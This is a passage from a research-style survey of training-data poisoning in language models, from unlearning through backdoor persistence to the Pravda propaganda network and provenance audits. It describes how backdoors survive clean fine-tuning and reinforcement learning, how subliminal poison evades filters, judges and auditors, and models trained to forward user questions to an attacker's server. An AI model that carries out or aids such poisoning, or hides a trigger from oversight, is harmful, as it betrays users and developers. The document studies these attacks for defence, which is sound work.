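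Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, attribute these mixed results to regularity, or how much the bad samples have in common. If each sample has its own random wrong label, the ones left in the retain set affect little beyond themselves. If the samples all share a pattern, a few are enough for the model to relearn the wrong response and apply it to every input with that pattern. Methods suited to one end of this scale failed badly at the other.

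The paper's own method, REM, is built on the assumption that the retain set will bring back some of the corruption. It adds new neurons to the trained network, steers the returning corruption into them, then discards them. This resembles the selective gradient masking of Shilov and colleagues, except that the developer can apply it after training. On CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers, REM was the only method tested that performed well at all three levels of regularity and at recall from 10% to 100%.

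Nobody seems to have tried REM on a language model, and it's unclear where planted redundancy would fall on the scale. The Varnholt pages share a claim but little wording. If the model stores the claim in one place, a method built for shared patterns might remove it even when given only some of the pages. If the model stores many loosely connected phrases instead, such a method would have less of a shared pattern to target. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording leads a model to attach facts to a person's name, which favours the first possibility.

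Unlearning can also be used to plant a backdoor. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Forgetting to Forget* that whoever controls the process can release a model that appears to have forgotten a subject but recalls it when a trigger is present.

### Clean training after the poison

The best-known early result on further training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models. One backdoor made a model write insecure code when a trigger was present. It stayed active through reinforcement learning meant to make the model helpful and harmless, according to the summary in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Hubinger's team put the backdoors in directly, so the result is little evidence of what attackers could do if they can only publish web pages.

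Also in 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, then ran clean later training. Later papers describe the outcome differently. Hu and colleagues cite this study and the work of Souly and colleagues as showing that poisoned behaviour survives. Souly and colleagues write that backdoors for getting past a model's safety training mostly did not survive in the 2024 study, and that their own pretraining attacks did not survive either. Both descriptions of the 2024 study can be right if some of the behaviours it tested lasted and others didn't. Souly and colleagues' own account is the better guide to their gibberish and language-switching attacks, so the well-known figure of 250 documents should not be read as the number needed to backdoor a finished chatbot.

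Poison added later can fade too. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poison from fine-tuning did not survive clean preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers.

The agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived further training and became stronger. With the common file path as its trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command on an average of 30.2% of prompts straight after pretraining, before it had learned the format of a conversation. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the rate rose to 92.0%. It stayed at about that level through preference training and reinforcement learning. With a single attempt at each prompt instead of 32, the final rate was 50.9%. The rate after pretraining ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across three runs that differed only in their randomness. A developer who tests a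 model right after pretraining can therefore find almost no sign of the backdoor and still end up with a dangerous agent.

Two other recent studies assume a far more powerful attacker, who trains the model, publishes its weights, and waits for someone to adapt it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 billion to 1.5 billion parameters. (This is a different team from the one that invented Heritage Pie.) The user first fine-tuned each model on clean examples of the task that the attacker had poisoned, and then on code and mathematics. An ordinary backdoor lost over 95% of its strength in the first round in two of the models. A backdoor optimised to last kept at least 99% of its strength through both rounds in all three.

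That last figure comes from a second round of training in which the user mixed in clean examples of the original task to preserve the model's skill at it. Without them, the trigger worked 67% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on the original task also fell. Practices that preserve a model's abilities may also preserve a backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through the training of programming agents. Developers first trained the models to imitate successful work by other agents, then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for solving software problems. The backdoor worked on every test case at the start. The table shows how often it worked afterwards, for an ordinary version and for one that the attacker had strengthened before release:

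| Model size | Ordinary, after imitation | Ordinary, after reinforcement | Strengthened, after imitation | Strengthened, after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Imitation accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and reinforcement learning barely weakened it further. The largest model is a doubtful case because inserting the backdoor had cut the number of test problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A developer would probably notice that and choose another model.

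Zhan and colleagues explain why some backdoors last using the same approximation that describes how one page reinforces another. Under it, a backdoor lasts longer if it starts out strong or if clean training happens to push the weights in its favour. In one comparison, the weakest versions worked 23% of the time after imitation and the strongest up to 95%. This suggests that planted redundancy could help indirectly, because if extra copies make a backdoor stronger during pretraining, it can lose more strength in later training and still work. No one has varied the number of copies to check this.

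Reinforcement learning can revive a backdoor that seems inactive. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the models would sometimes forward a user's question to an outside server run by the attacker. After fine-tuning, the models forwarded at most 0.2% of questions. After reinforcement learning on clean data, they forwarded 40–98% of questions like those in training and 13–30% of unfamiliar ones. The server supplied correct answers, so the training rewarded the models for using it.

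This works only if the attacker's server stays online and the developer lets models reach it during training. It doesn't apply to gibberish or a false claim about glue, because neither would earn a reward. In a model with a lower poisoning rate of 2%, the same reinforcement learning did not bring the backdoor out. Deleting part of the poison could therefore be worth doing even when the developer can't measure any effect. But a test that finds a backdoor inactive after deletion is not conclusive if the model will still undergo reinforcement learning.

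### Poison that no document states

Every page about Varnholt states, in some wording, that she invented the glue. By contrast, *Phantom Transfer* describes an attack on fine-tuning data in which no single example needs to mention the target.

It builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on strings of numbers written by another model that preferred owls, and the fine-tuned model came to prefer owls too. The effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different families, so it looked like a curiosity that depended on shared weights.

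In the newer attack, a teacher model answered everyday questions under instructions to be brief and to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers then discarded every answer that a keyword filter or a language model connected with the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. But a student model fine-tuned on them began to name the target when asked for its favourite leader or country, which students trained on clean answers almost never did. The attack worked even when teacher and student came from different model families, such as Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but its strength was hard to predict. The same pro-Reagan method had a success rate of 96% in Qwen3-14B and 6% in Gemma-4-12B.

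The researchers tested 11 data-level defences, although one of them just deletes 10% of the data at random and serves as a control. The others included filters for unusual word frequencies, language-model judges, four methods that look for suspicious clusters or outliers among embeddings, and a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison. In the strongest version of the judge, the researchers told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. In another defence, a language model paraphrased every answer in the dataset. The table shows how often the student then named the target:

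| Target | Student | Random deletion | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 55% | 22% |
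| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The paper calls the reductions from the judge and the paraphrasing marginal. That is fair for the judge, but paraphrasing more than halved the rate in four of the eight cases. The classifier stopped the pro-Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini completely but left the other three at 34–56%. Each rate comes from about 50 questions, so small differences mean little. Still, no defence stopped the attack in every case, and a developer would not normally have samples of the poison to train a classifier on.

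The filters failed because they barely distinguished poisoned answers from clean ones. None of the word-frequency filters or judges flagged more than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the share of clean answers that the simpler versions flagged by mistake. Yet a word-frequency filter and a judge each caught every sample of an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger.

This makes it a different threat from planted redundancy. A developer who finds one page about Varnholt can search for the rest by her name, but finding one of these poisoned answers, such as a correct temperature conversion, doesn't help find another. No one can write a forget set by restating the message unless they already know it. The researchers don't know what carries the message. They suggest that models learn in pretraining to associate certain ways of writing with certain subjects, so that thousands of slightly slanted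 answers add up to a preference. Consistent with this, open-ended questions, which allow the teacher's wording to vary more, produced much stronger poison than questions with only a few reasonable answers.

This secrecy requires the attacker to poison a large share of the data. Most of the datasets were 100% poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, 2,000 poisoned answers with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 with 6,000, so success depended on the percentage of poisoned answers rather than their number. An attacker can reach such percentages by supplying a fine-tuning dataset of a few thousand examples, but not by posting pages that end up among trillions of training tokens.

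The dependence on percentage also limits what the experiments can show about deletion. Randomly deleting a tenth, or even half, of a fully poisoned dataset leaves the rest fully poisoned. In a web corpus, deleting half of the planted pages roughly halves their share, which should weaken any preference that depends on that share. That this attack survives random deletion is therefore not evidence that planted redundancy works.

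The researchers also made a version with a trigger, in which a mention of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. Half of the 50,000 examples were clean. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing, but a reversed version, in which a mention of Catholicism was meant to make the model favour Reagan, worked much worse.

Audits of the finished model did better than filters, at least against the simple attack. When the researchers asked a pro-Reagan model directly about its preferences, a judge flagged it as abnormal in 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool that questions a model over many turns, scored the two about the same. Direct questions were also much less effective against the version with a trigger, because an auditor who never mentions Reagan has little chance of seeing a preference that appears only when he is mentioned.

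### One trigger or many

Varied wording helps an attacker hide a claim, but a backdoor's trigger is harder to vary. If 300 documents all teach a model to respond to the same string, each probably contains that string, so a developer who recognises it in one can find the others by exact search. An attacker could avoid this by using many differently worded triggers, but whether that would work depends on how the model treats them.

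If the model learns each trigger separately, using more triggers requires more documents. Splitting 250 documents among ten unrelated triggers leaves 25 for each, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the gibberish experiment. If the model instead learns what the triggers have in common, the documents reinforce one another, as the Varnholt pages do. A defender would then have to find documents that share neither wording nor an exact trigger.

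No published study appears to compare many paraphrased triggers with one repeated trigger. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), several differently worded triggers worked more than 91% of the time in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 200 poisoned samples per setting. But each trigger led to a different target, such as a brand, so the experiment did not test whether several triggers for the same behaviour support one another.

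The experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closer, comparing a fixed rare string with a family of file paths that shared a name. With the same share of poisoned data, the fixed string worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model, far fewer than the paths did. This suggests that variety need not weaken a backdoor, but the two triggers differed in other ways. The paths were a natural part of the user's request, while the rare string appeared in a block of unrelated text. The paths also shared one word, which a developer could search for.

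A proper test would vary only whether the trigger is one phrase or many paraphrases of it, while keeping constant the behaviour, the number of documents and how the trigger reaches the model. To test planted redundancy, researchers would also have to delete part of the poisoned data and retrain the model.

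## Planted text already found on the open web

Outside the laboratory, several campaigns already publish the same claims many times. The best documented is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites that began in April 2022. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), it has about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. The sites republish and translate material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin commentators and officials, and produce no original reporting. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

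Hardly anyone reads the sites, and one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably writing for AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Another Russian operation, the Social Design Agency, stated such an aim explicitly in papers that were later leaked. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the agency planned imitation Wikipedias and about 200,000 web pages for Germany to influence search engines and chatbots.

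Both operations evidently aim for influence. Nothing published suggests that either repeats its claims so that some copies will survive a developer's deletion, but the repetition could still have that effect. NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding domains, and that blocking all of them would leave the same claims on the sites they came from. Translation also hides copies from searches for shared wording. Within one language, though, ordinary deduplication should catch more of these pages than of the Varnholt pages, because the network mostly republishes text instead of rewriting it.

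### What reached Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) is the most direct check on whether this text is reaching AI developers. DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, audited Common Crawl and found that the archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

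Those 40,000 pages had not yet gone through any developer's filters. Even if a single monthly crawl of 2 billion pages contained all of them, they would make up 0.002% of it, though their share of the text on an obscure subject could be far higher. DFRLab expects that they will "almost certainly" skew future models, and cites the finding that 250 documents can poison a model. But that finding comes from a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, and the 40,000 pages cover many different stories. DFRLab did not count how many pages repeat any one claim, which is the number that matters for deletion.

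DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, had memorised propaganda. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. A base model has not had the chatbot training that can hide what a model has memorised. It also answers without searching the web, so a long and specific passage that it reproduces almost certainly comes from its weights.

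The test could not cover the Pravda network because the model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, when Common Crawl had collected at most a handful of English Pravda pages. DFRLab instead used a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.

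This is good evidence that a piece of state propaganda got through Meta's filters. But it is one article, and the known copies are repeated captures of the same text, not rewordings. Repeated captures can survive deduplication. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a public training corpus deduplicated within each crawl but not across crawls. Removing duplicates across the whole corpus would have left 58 million.

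DFRLab ran the same test on Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, but could not get the model to reproduce any of the site's content, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this to mean that Doppelgänger has made little progress in compromising models. But Meta may still have trained on the pages. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely reproduce text that appeared only a few times in their training data, and models can learn a claim from a page without being able to reproduce it.

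A page's design can affect whether crawlers capture its text. Many sites run by Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive holds only empty pages for those articles. Press releases on Glassbridge domains load without JavaScript, and the model reproduced one from a Chinese state broadcaster almost word for word.

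### Copies on unrelated sites

DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out harmful material before training. Some developers already do this. *TildeOpen LLM*, a 2026 report on a multilingual model, describes removing the Pravda domains and others under EU sanctions, and filtering Russian-language text by topic.

A list of domains misses copies posted elsewhere. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how far state text had spread in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, shared long runs of words with articles from a set of about 730,000 that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

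Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so deleting every page from those domains would leave about 2.7 million matching documents in the corpus. The true number of copies is probably higher because a search for shared runs of words misses paraphrases.

Waight and colleagues also provide better evidence than any chatbot audit that such text affects a model's weights. They gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. Messing, a co-author, has since reported substantially higher rates for newer models. The team also continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Ordinary Chinese web text moved the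 answers in the same direction, but less.

That experiment gave the model the articles in concentrated form and did not test whether the rest would have been enough if some had been deleted. Waight and colleagues believe that China's influence on models has so far been unintentional. The government repeats itself to persuade people, and other websites copy the text.

Filtering by content would catch more of this text than filtering by domain, but it is harder to do well. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the pages that did, because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.73 out of 1. Smaller models often mistook pages about a narrative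 for pages that endorsed it, so a developer who filtered with them could delete pages that debunk a hoax.

### Why two audits of chatbots disagree

Most of the public argument about the Pravda network is about what chatbots tell their users. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, with one that assumed the claim was true, and with a request written as if from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no useful response in the rest.

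Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a much lower rate. On one day in April 2025, they gave four chatbots 13 prompts, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

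The third criticism explains part of the gap. Under its published rules, NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution", while Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. This choice can greatly change the results. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a newer audit commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in 70% and 71% of answers. But they presented the claim as true in only 28% and 48% of those cases, or about 20% and 34% of all answers.

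| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | GDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots or models | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 256 |
| Claims tested | 15 claims, each asked about in three ways | 5 prompts from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage |
| What counted | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat |
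| Result | 33.55% | 5% | 70% and 71% |

Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the rest. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the claim was true or tried to get the chatbot to spread it. A chatbot that writes a false article on request may just be following instructions, regardless of any planted text. The first two audits are much closer on citations, which depend less on an analyst's judgement. NewsGuard found links to Pravda stories in 56 of its 450 answers (12%), and Alyukov and colleagues found them in 8%.

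Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of these citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Of the 34 Pravda citations they found, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from their own prompts on obscure claims. The prompts on widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, citations should have appeared across all kinds of prompt.

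The pattern fits the researchers' explanation, but a defender should also expect it from planted text. A hoax about an invented chemist sits in a data void, where no honest sources contradict it as they would a hoax about a famous chemist. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

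Honest publishers may also be widening the gaps by blocking crawlers. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state and public media pages in English FineWeb in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The last sharp rise came mainly from independent public broadcasters blocking crawlers, which cut the number of their pages several-fold. Both figures use 2025 judgements of who controls each outlet; with 2022 judgements, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State and public media together made up only 0.19% of the corpus in 2025, so these shares are weak evidence about the balance between propaganda and the rest of the press.

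### What the chatbots found by searching

Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues measured what the models had learned in training. Many of the chatbots could search the web while answering, and neither audit compared their answers with search on and off. A chatbot could therefore repeat a false claim because its search found a Pravda page, even if it had trained on none, or correct a false claim it had learned in training because its search found a fact-check.

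Dates show that at least some of the answers came from search. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its results on 6 March, too soon for a developer to have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model. In *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier discusses a journalist who published a web page of made-up claims about his own skill at eating hot dogs. Chatbots repeated the claims within 24 hours, so they must have found the page by searching, not through training as the post's title suggests.

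NewsGuard nevertheless wrote that 3.6 million Pravda articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The network published that many articles in 2024, but the chatbots in the audit cited 92 different articles, some of them published in 2025.

Search does not explain every false answer either. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used Pravda links as support. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, yet almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or followed the wording of the question, but the audit cannot show which.

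When GDI blocked a list of 191 sites, the number of Claude's answers that drew on search results from those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 and 13 of the 34. The sample is too small to prove that blocking had no effect, but the result is what one would expect if other sites carried the same claims. A developer who deletes known domains from a training corpus faces the same problem.

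### Campaigns to feed AI crawlers false text

In 2026, opponents of AI began openly recruiting people to poison training data. Poison Fountain, which started in January, asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Futurism says only that this could in theory damage models if enough people took part. No published test appears to have found an effect on any trained model.

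A Reddit group called r/poisonai, also created in January, has drawn more attention. Its members post absurd stories as if they were news, and it had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In June, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature repeated as fact a story from the group that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is clearly satire.

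The evidence suggests that DuckDuckGo's AI feature found a false story of Donald Trump's death through search rather than learning it in training. The OECD's incident database entry, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), attributes the error to poisoned training data in a passage that an AI system wrote. But the invented death was dated 7 June and the entry is from 25 June, which leaves little time for training. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* also reports that the feature used Reddit as its source and has since stopped giving the false answer.

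A developer could remove every r/poisonai post from a corpus by excluding one section of Reddit, but the story of Trump's death would remain because a site called WKNA49 News reported it as fact. The Reddit post has Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promising "super powers like spider-man" from the vice president's bite, while the news version has him advising that the bite would confer "biological benefits".

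## What an audit of a corpus's sources would have to detect

The Reddit post about Trump and the WKNA49 article tell the same invented story in different words. A developer who counts pages would count two sources, although both probably come from one joke. The Varnholt hoax has the same structure on a larger scale, with one attacker behind 300 pages on 40 websites. A provenance audit would have to detect such a shared origin from the pages alone.

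An auditor would first group documents by the claims they make, so that all pages crediting Varnholt with the glue are grouped together regardless of wording. The auditor would then estimate how many independent origins each group has. A claim on 300 pages is probably common knowledge if those pages have 200 origins, but it could be a hoax or a press release if they have only one. No published system appears to do both steps on a pretraining corpus, but researchers have built and tested some of the parts, mostly for other purposes.

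### Grouping documents by claim

A language model can read a page and list its claims in a standard form, such as "Ilse Varnholt / invented / waterproof glue". Two pages that produce the same entry should be grouped together even if they share no phrase. This is practical for a large developer. A model uses about a third as much computation to read a token as to train on it, so reading the corpus with a model a tenth the size of the new one would add roughly 3% to the computation used for training, plus whatever is needed to write out the claims.

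An auditor who already suspects a claim can search for it. The search engine in *SoftMatcha 2* can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, using a 21.6-terabyte index, and finds matches even when some words are changed, missing or added. But the words must appear in the same order as in the query, so a search for "Varnholt invented the glue" could miss "the glue that Varnholt invented".

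Grouping pages by claim can put a page that makes a claim with one that debunks it, because a short entry can lose the difference. It can also separate pages that belong together, for example if one says that Varnholt invented the glue and another says only that it came out of her workshop.

### Shared errors as evidence of copying

Before language models, database researchers faced a similar problem when they combined facts from many websites and found that some sites had copied others. Their main insight was that shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct facts. Independent sources that know the facts will agree on them, but they seldom make the same mistake by chance because there are many ways to be wrong.

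Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this into a formula. Suppose two sources give the same true value for t items, the same false value for f items, and different values for d items. The odds that they are independent are

(1 − α)/α × [(1 − ε)/(1 − ε + cε)]ᵗ × [ε/(cn + ε − cε)]ᶠ × [1/(1 − c)]ᵈ

Here α is the initial probability that one source copied from the other, ε is the error rate, n is the number of possible false values for each item, and c is the share of a copier's values that are copied. For a set of online bookshops, Dong and colleagues used α = 0.2, ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 100. With these settings, the odds of independence start at 4 to 1. Each shared true value divides them by 1.2, each disagreement multiplies them by 5, and each shared false value divides them by about 400.

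Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, give an example in which ten sources name the capitals of five US states. These are four of them, relabelled:

| State | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Trenton | Trenton | Atlantic | Atlantic |
| Arizona | Phoenix | Phoenix | Phoenix | Phoenix |
| New York | Albany | Albany | New York | New York |
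| Florida | no answer | Orlando | Miami | Miami |
| Texas | Austin | Austin | Houston | Arlington |

A and B agree on four true values, so the odds are about 1.9 to 1 that they are independent. C and D also agree on four values, but three of these are wrong. Even after allowing for their disagreement over Texas, the odds are almost 4 million to 1 that one copied from the other. A refined formula that also uses each source's accuracy gives a probability of copying of 21% for the first pair and 99.996% for the second.

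The calculation depends on which values are false, and that is hard to judge without knowing who copied from whom. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate which sources copied, give copied values less weight in a vote on which values are true, use the winners to estimate copying again, and repeat until the answers settle. In the vote, a site that certainly copied from one site already counted has a weight of 1 − c, or 0.2, and a site that certainly copied from two has a weight of 0.04. If all 40 Varnholt sites copied from one another, their combined weight would be 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or about that of 1.25 independent sources.

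On real listings from 877 bookshops, a simple majority vote gave the right authors for 71 of 100 books. Allowing for copying between shops raised this to 83, and also allowing for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89.

The method can also accept a false claim when no source states the truth. In the capitals example, none of the ten sources names Tallahassee, Florida's actual capital, and the method ends up 92% confident in Orlando. Because no page contradicts the Varnholt claim, the method would accept it as true too, and each detail the pages share would divide the odds of independence by 1.2 instead of 400. Ten shared details would lower the odds only from 4 to 1 to about 0.65 to 1. An auditor can partly compensate by giving extra weight to details that appear nowhere outside the group, such as the name of Varnholt's invented workshop.

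Dong and colleagues also tested deliberate deception. They set a growing group of falsifiers against 25 ordinary sources, only five of them independent. When the falsifiers copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them could not establish a single false value. But when each copied only half of its other values and picked the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough when they copied 80% of their other values from a source that was perfectly accurate apart from the lie. Falsifiers copying from an accurate source needed more than 700 members to establish five lies, while those copying half their values could establish 50 lies with 100 or fewer.

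Copy detection is therefore good at catching a network that repeats itself but poor at catching one lie among many correct statements. The Varnholt attacker tells only one lie, so is harder to detect. A test suggested in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) may help. It compares a source's accuracy on what it shares with another source to its accuracy on everything else, and a large difference suggests that the source copied part of its content. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared mistakes fails when sources copy from an accurate source, and that several sites may copy from a common source or through a chain of others.

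Comparing every pair of sites would take too long on the web, since a million sites make 500 billion pairs. Li and colleagues avoid most of these comparisons with an index that lists, for each value, the sources that give it. They start with the values most likely to be false and compare only sources that share at least one of them. This made copy detection 100 to 1,000 times faster. The index entry for Varnholt's glue would list 40 sites, or 780 pairs, which a laptop could compare in moments. But all of this work used tables of facts, and errors in extracting claims from web pages would make the results less reliable.

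### Signals outside the text

If 300 pages about Varnholt, an obscure chemist, appear within two weeks, somebody probably coordinated them. An attacker can avoid this signal by publishing slowly, and can put any date on a page, but can't add pages to existing web archives. Common Crawl has snapshots going back to 2008, and libraries have scanned millions of older books. If Varnholt invented a famous product long ago, some trace of her should predate the first planted page. The absence of any earlier trace is probably the hardest signal for an attacker to hide, but it doesn't help with claims about recent events, and some real people left few traces too.

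**Ownership and hosting.** Sites under common control may share a registrant, a server, a security certificate or an advertising account, and investigators often find networks this way. This evidence is easy to lose, because converting a web page to plain text removes the account codes in its source. Shared addresses can also mislead, because large hosting companies put huge numbers of unrelated sites behind the same ones. Registrars hide most owners' names, and a careful attacker can use separate accounts. This evidence is no help when an attacker posts comments on other people's sites. Where it works, an auditor can find sites that nobody has listed, whereas DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl started from networks researchers already knew. It would also give the voting defences a better way to group sites.

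Pages written in good faith often cite the source of a claim. An auditor who follows these citations back may find that 50 articles rest on one interview, and can see which articles copied from which. Pages in a planted network may instead link mostly to each other, or their citations may lead in a circle. An attacker can also leave links out or add links to respectable sites that don't support the claim, so the auditor needs to check what the linked pages contain.

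**Machine-written style.** An attacker who needs 300 versions of a claim will probably generate them with a language model. Pages from one model and one set of instructions may have similar openings, paragraph lengths and favourite phrases. But many honest publishers now write with the same models, so style is more useful for comparing pages about one claim than for filtering a whole corpus. An attacker can also use several models to vary the style. Checking style doesn't help against poison like that in *Phantom Transfer*, which detectors could barely distinguish from clean text.

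Several weak signals together can make a strong case if they are independent. Sites with the same owner usually also share a host and link to each other, so an auditor who counts those as three independent pieces of evidence will be too confident.

### Tracing an answer back to its data

An auditor can also start from the model. If it names Varnholt as the inventor of waterproof glue, an influence function estimates how much each training document z contributed to that answer q:

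influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and H, the Hessian, is a table of numbers that describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. Without H, the expression is the same product of gradients that determines how much one page about Varnholt reinforces another. For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to calculate, so every practical method approximates it.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) scored all 365 million passages in a 160-billion-token corpus for their influence on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its method, TrackStar, was best at finding passages that raised the probability of the model's answer, but BM25, a common search method that favours rare words, was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many of the passages TrackStar found only made the model more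 familiar with a name or a type of answer. The corpus was also much smaller than the one used to train Llama 3, which had 15 trillion tokens, more than 90 times as many.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) checked such methods by retraining. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that supported the facts the first had learned. For the facts that only the first model knew, they examined the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential. At best, 26% of these sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, compared with 35% for models trained on a different corpus. With one of the better methods, 66% of the top Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one part.

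The first model gave correct answers for about 660 of the facts that Wikipedia supported. Surprisingly, the second model, retrained without the supporting sentences, got only 261 of these wrong. The models chose from a list of possible answers, so the second model could get many right from general associations, and the filter probably missed some sentences. A correct answer after deletion is therefore poor evidence of leftover copies if the model could have guessed it. This should matter less for Varnholt, whose name a model is unlikely to guess.

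### Why redundancy spreads the credit thinly

If 300 planted pages together teach a claim, each page's share of the credit is small, and a small score is hard to pick out in a large corpus. If one unrelated document in a million scored as high as a typical planted page, a corpus of 3.2 billion documents would contain about 3,200 such documents in addition to the 300 planted pages.

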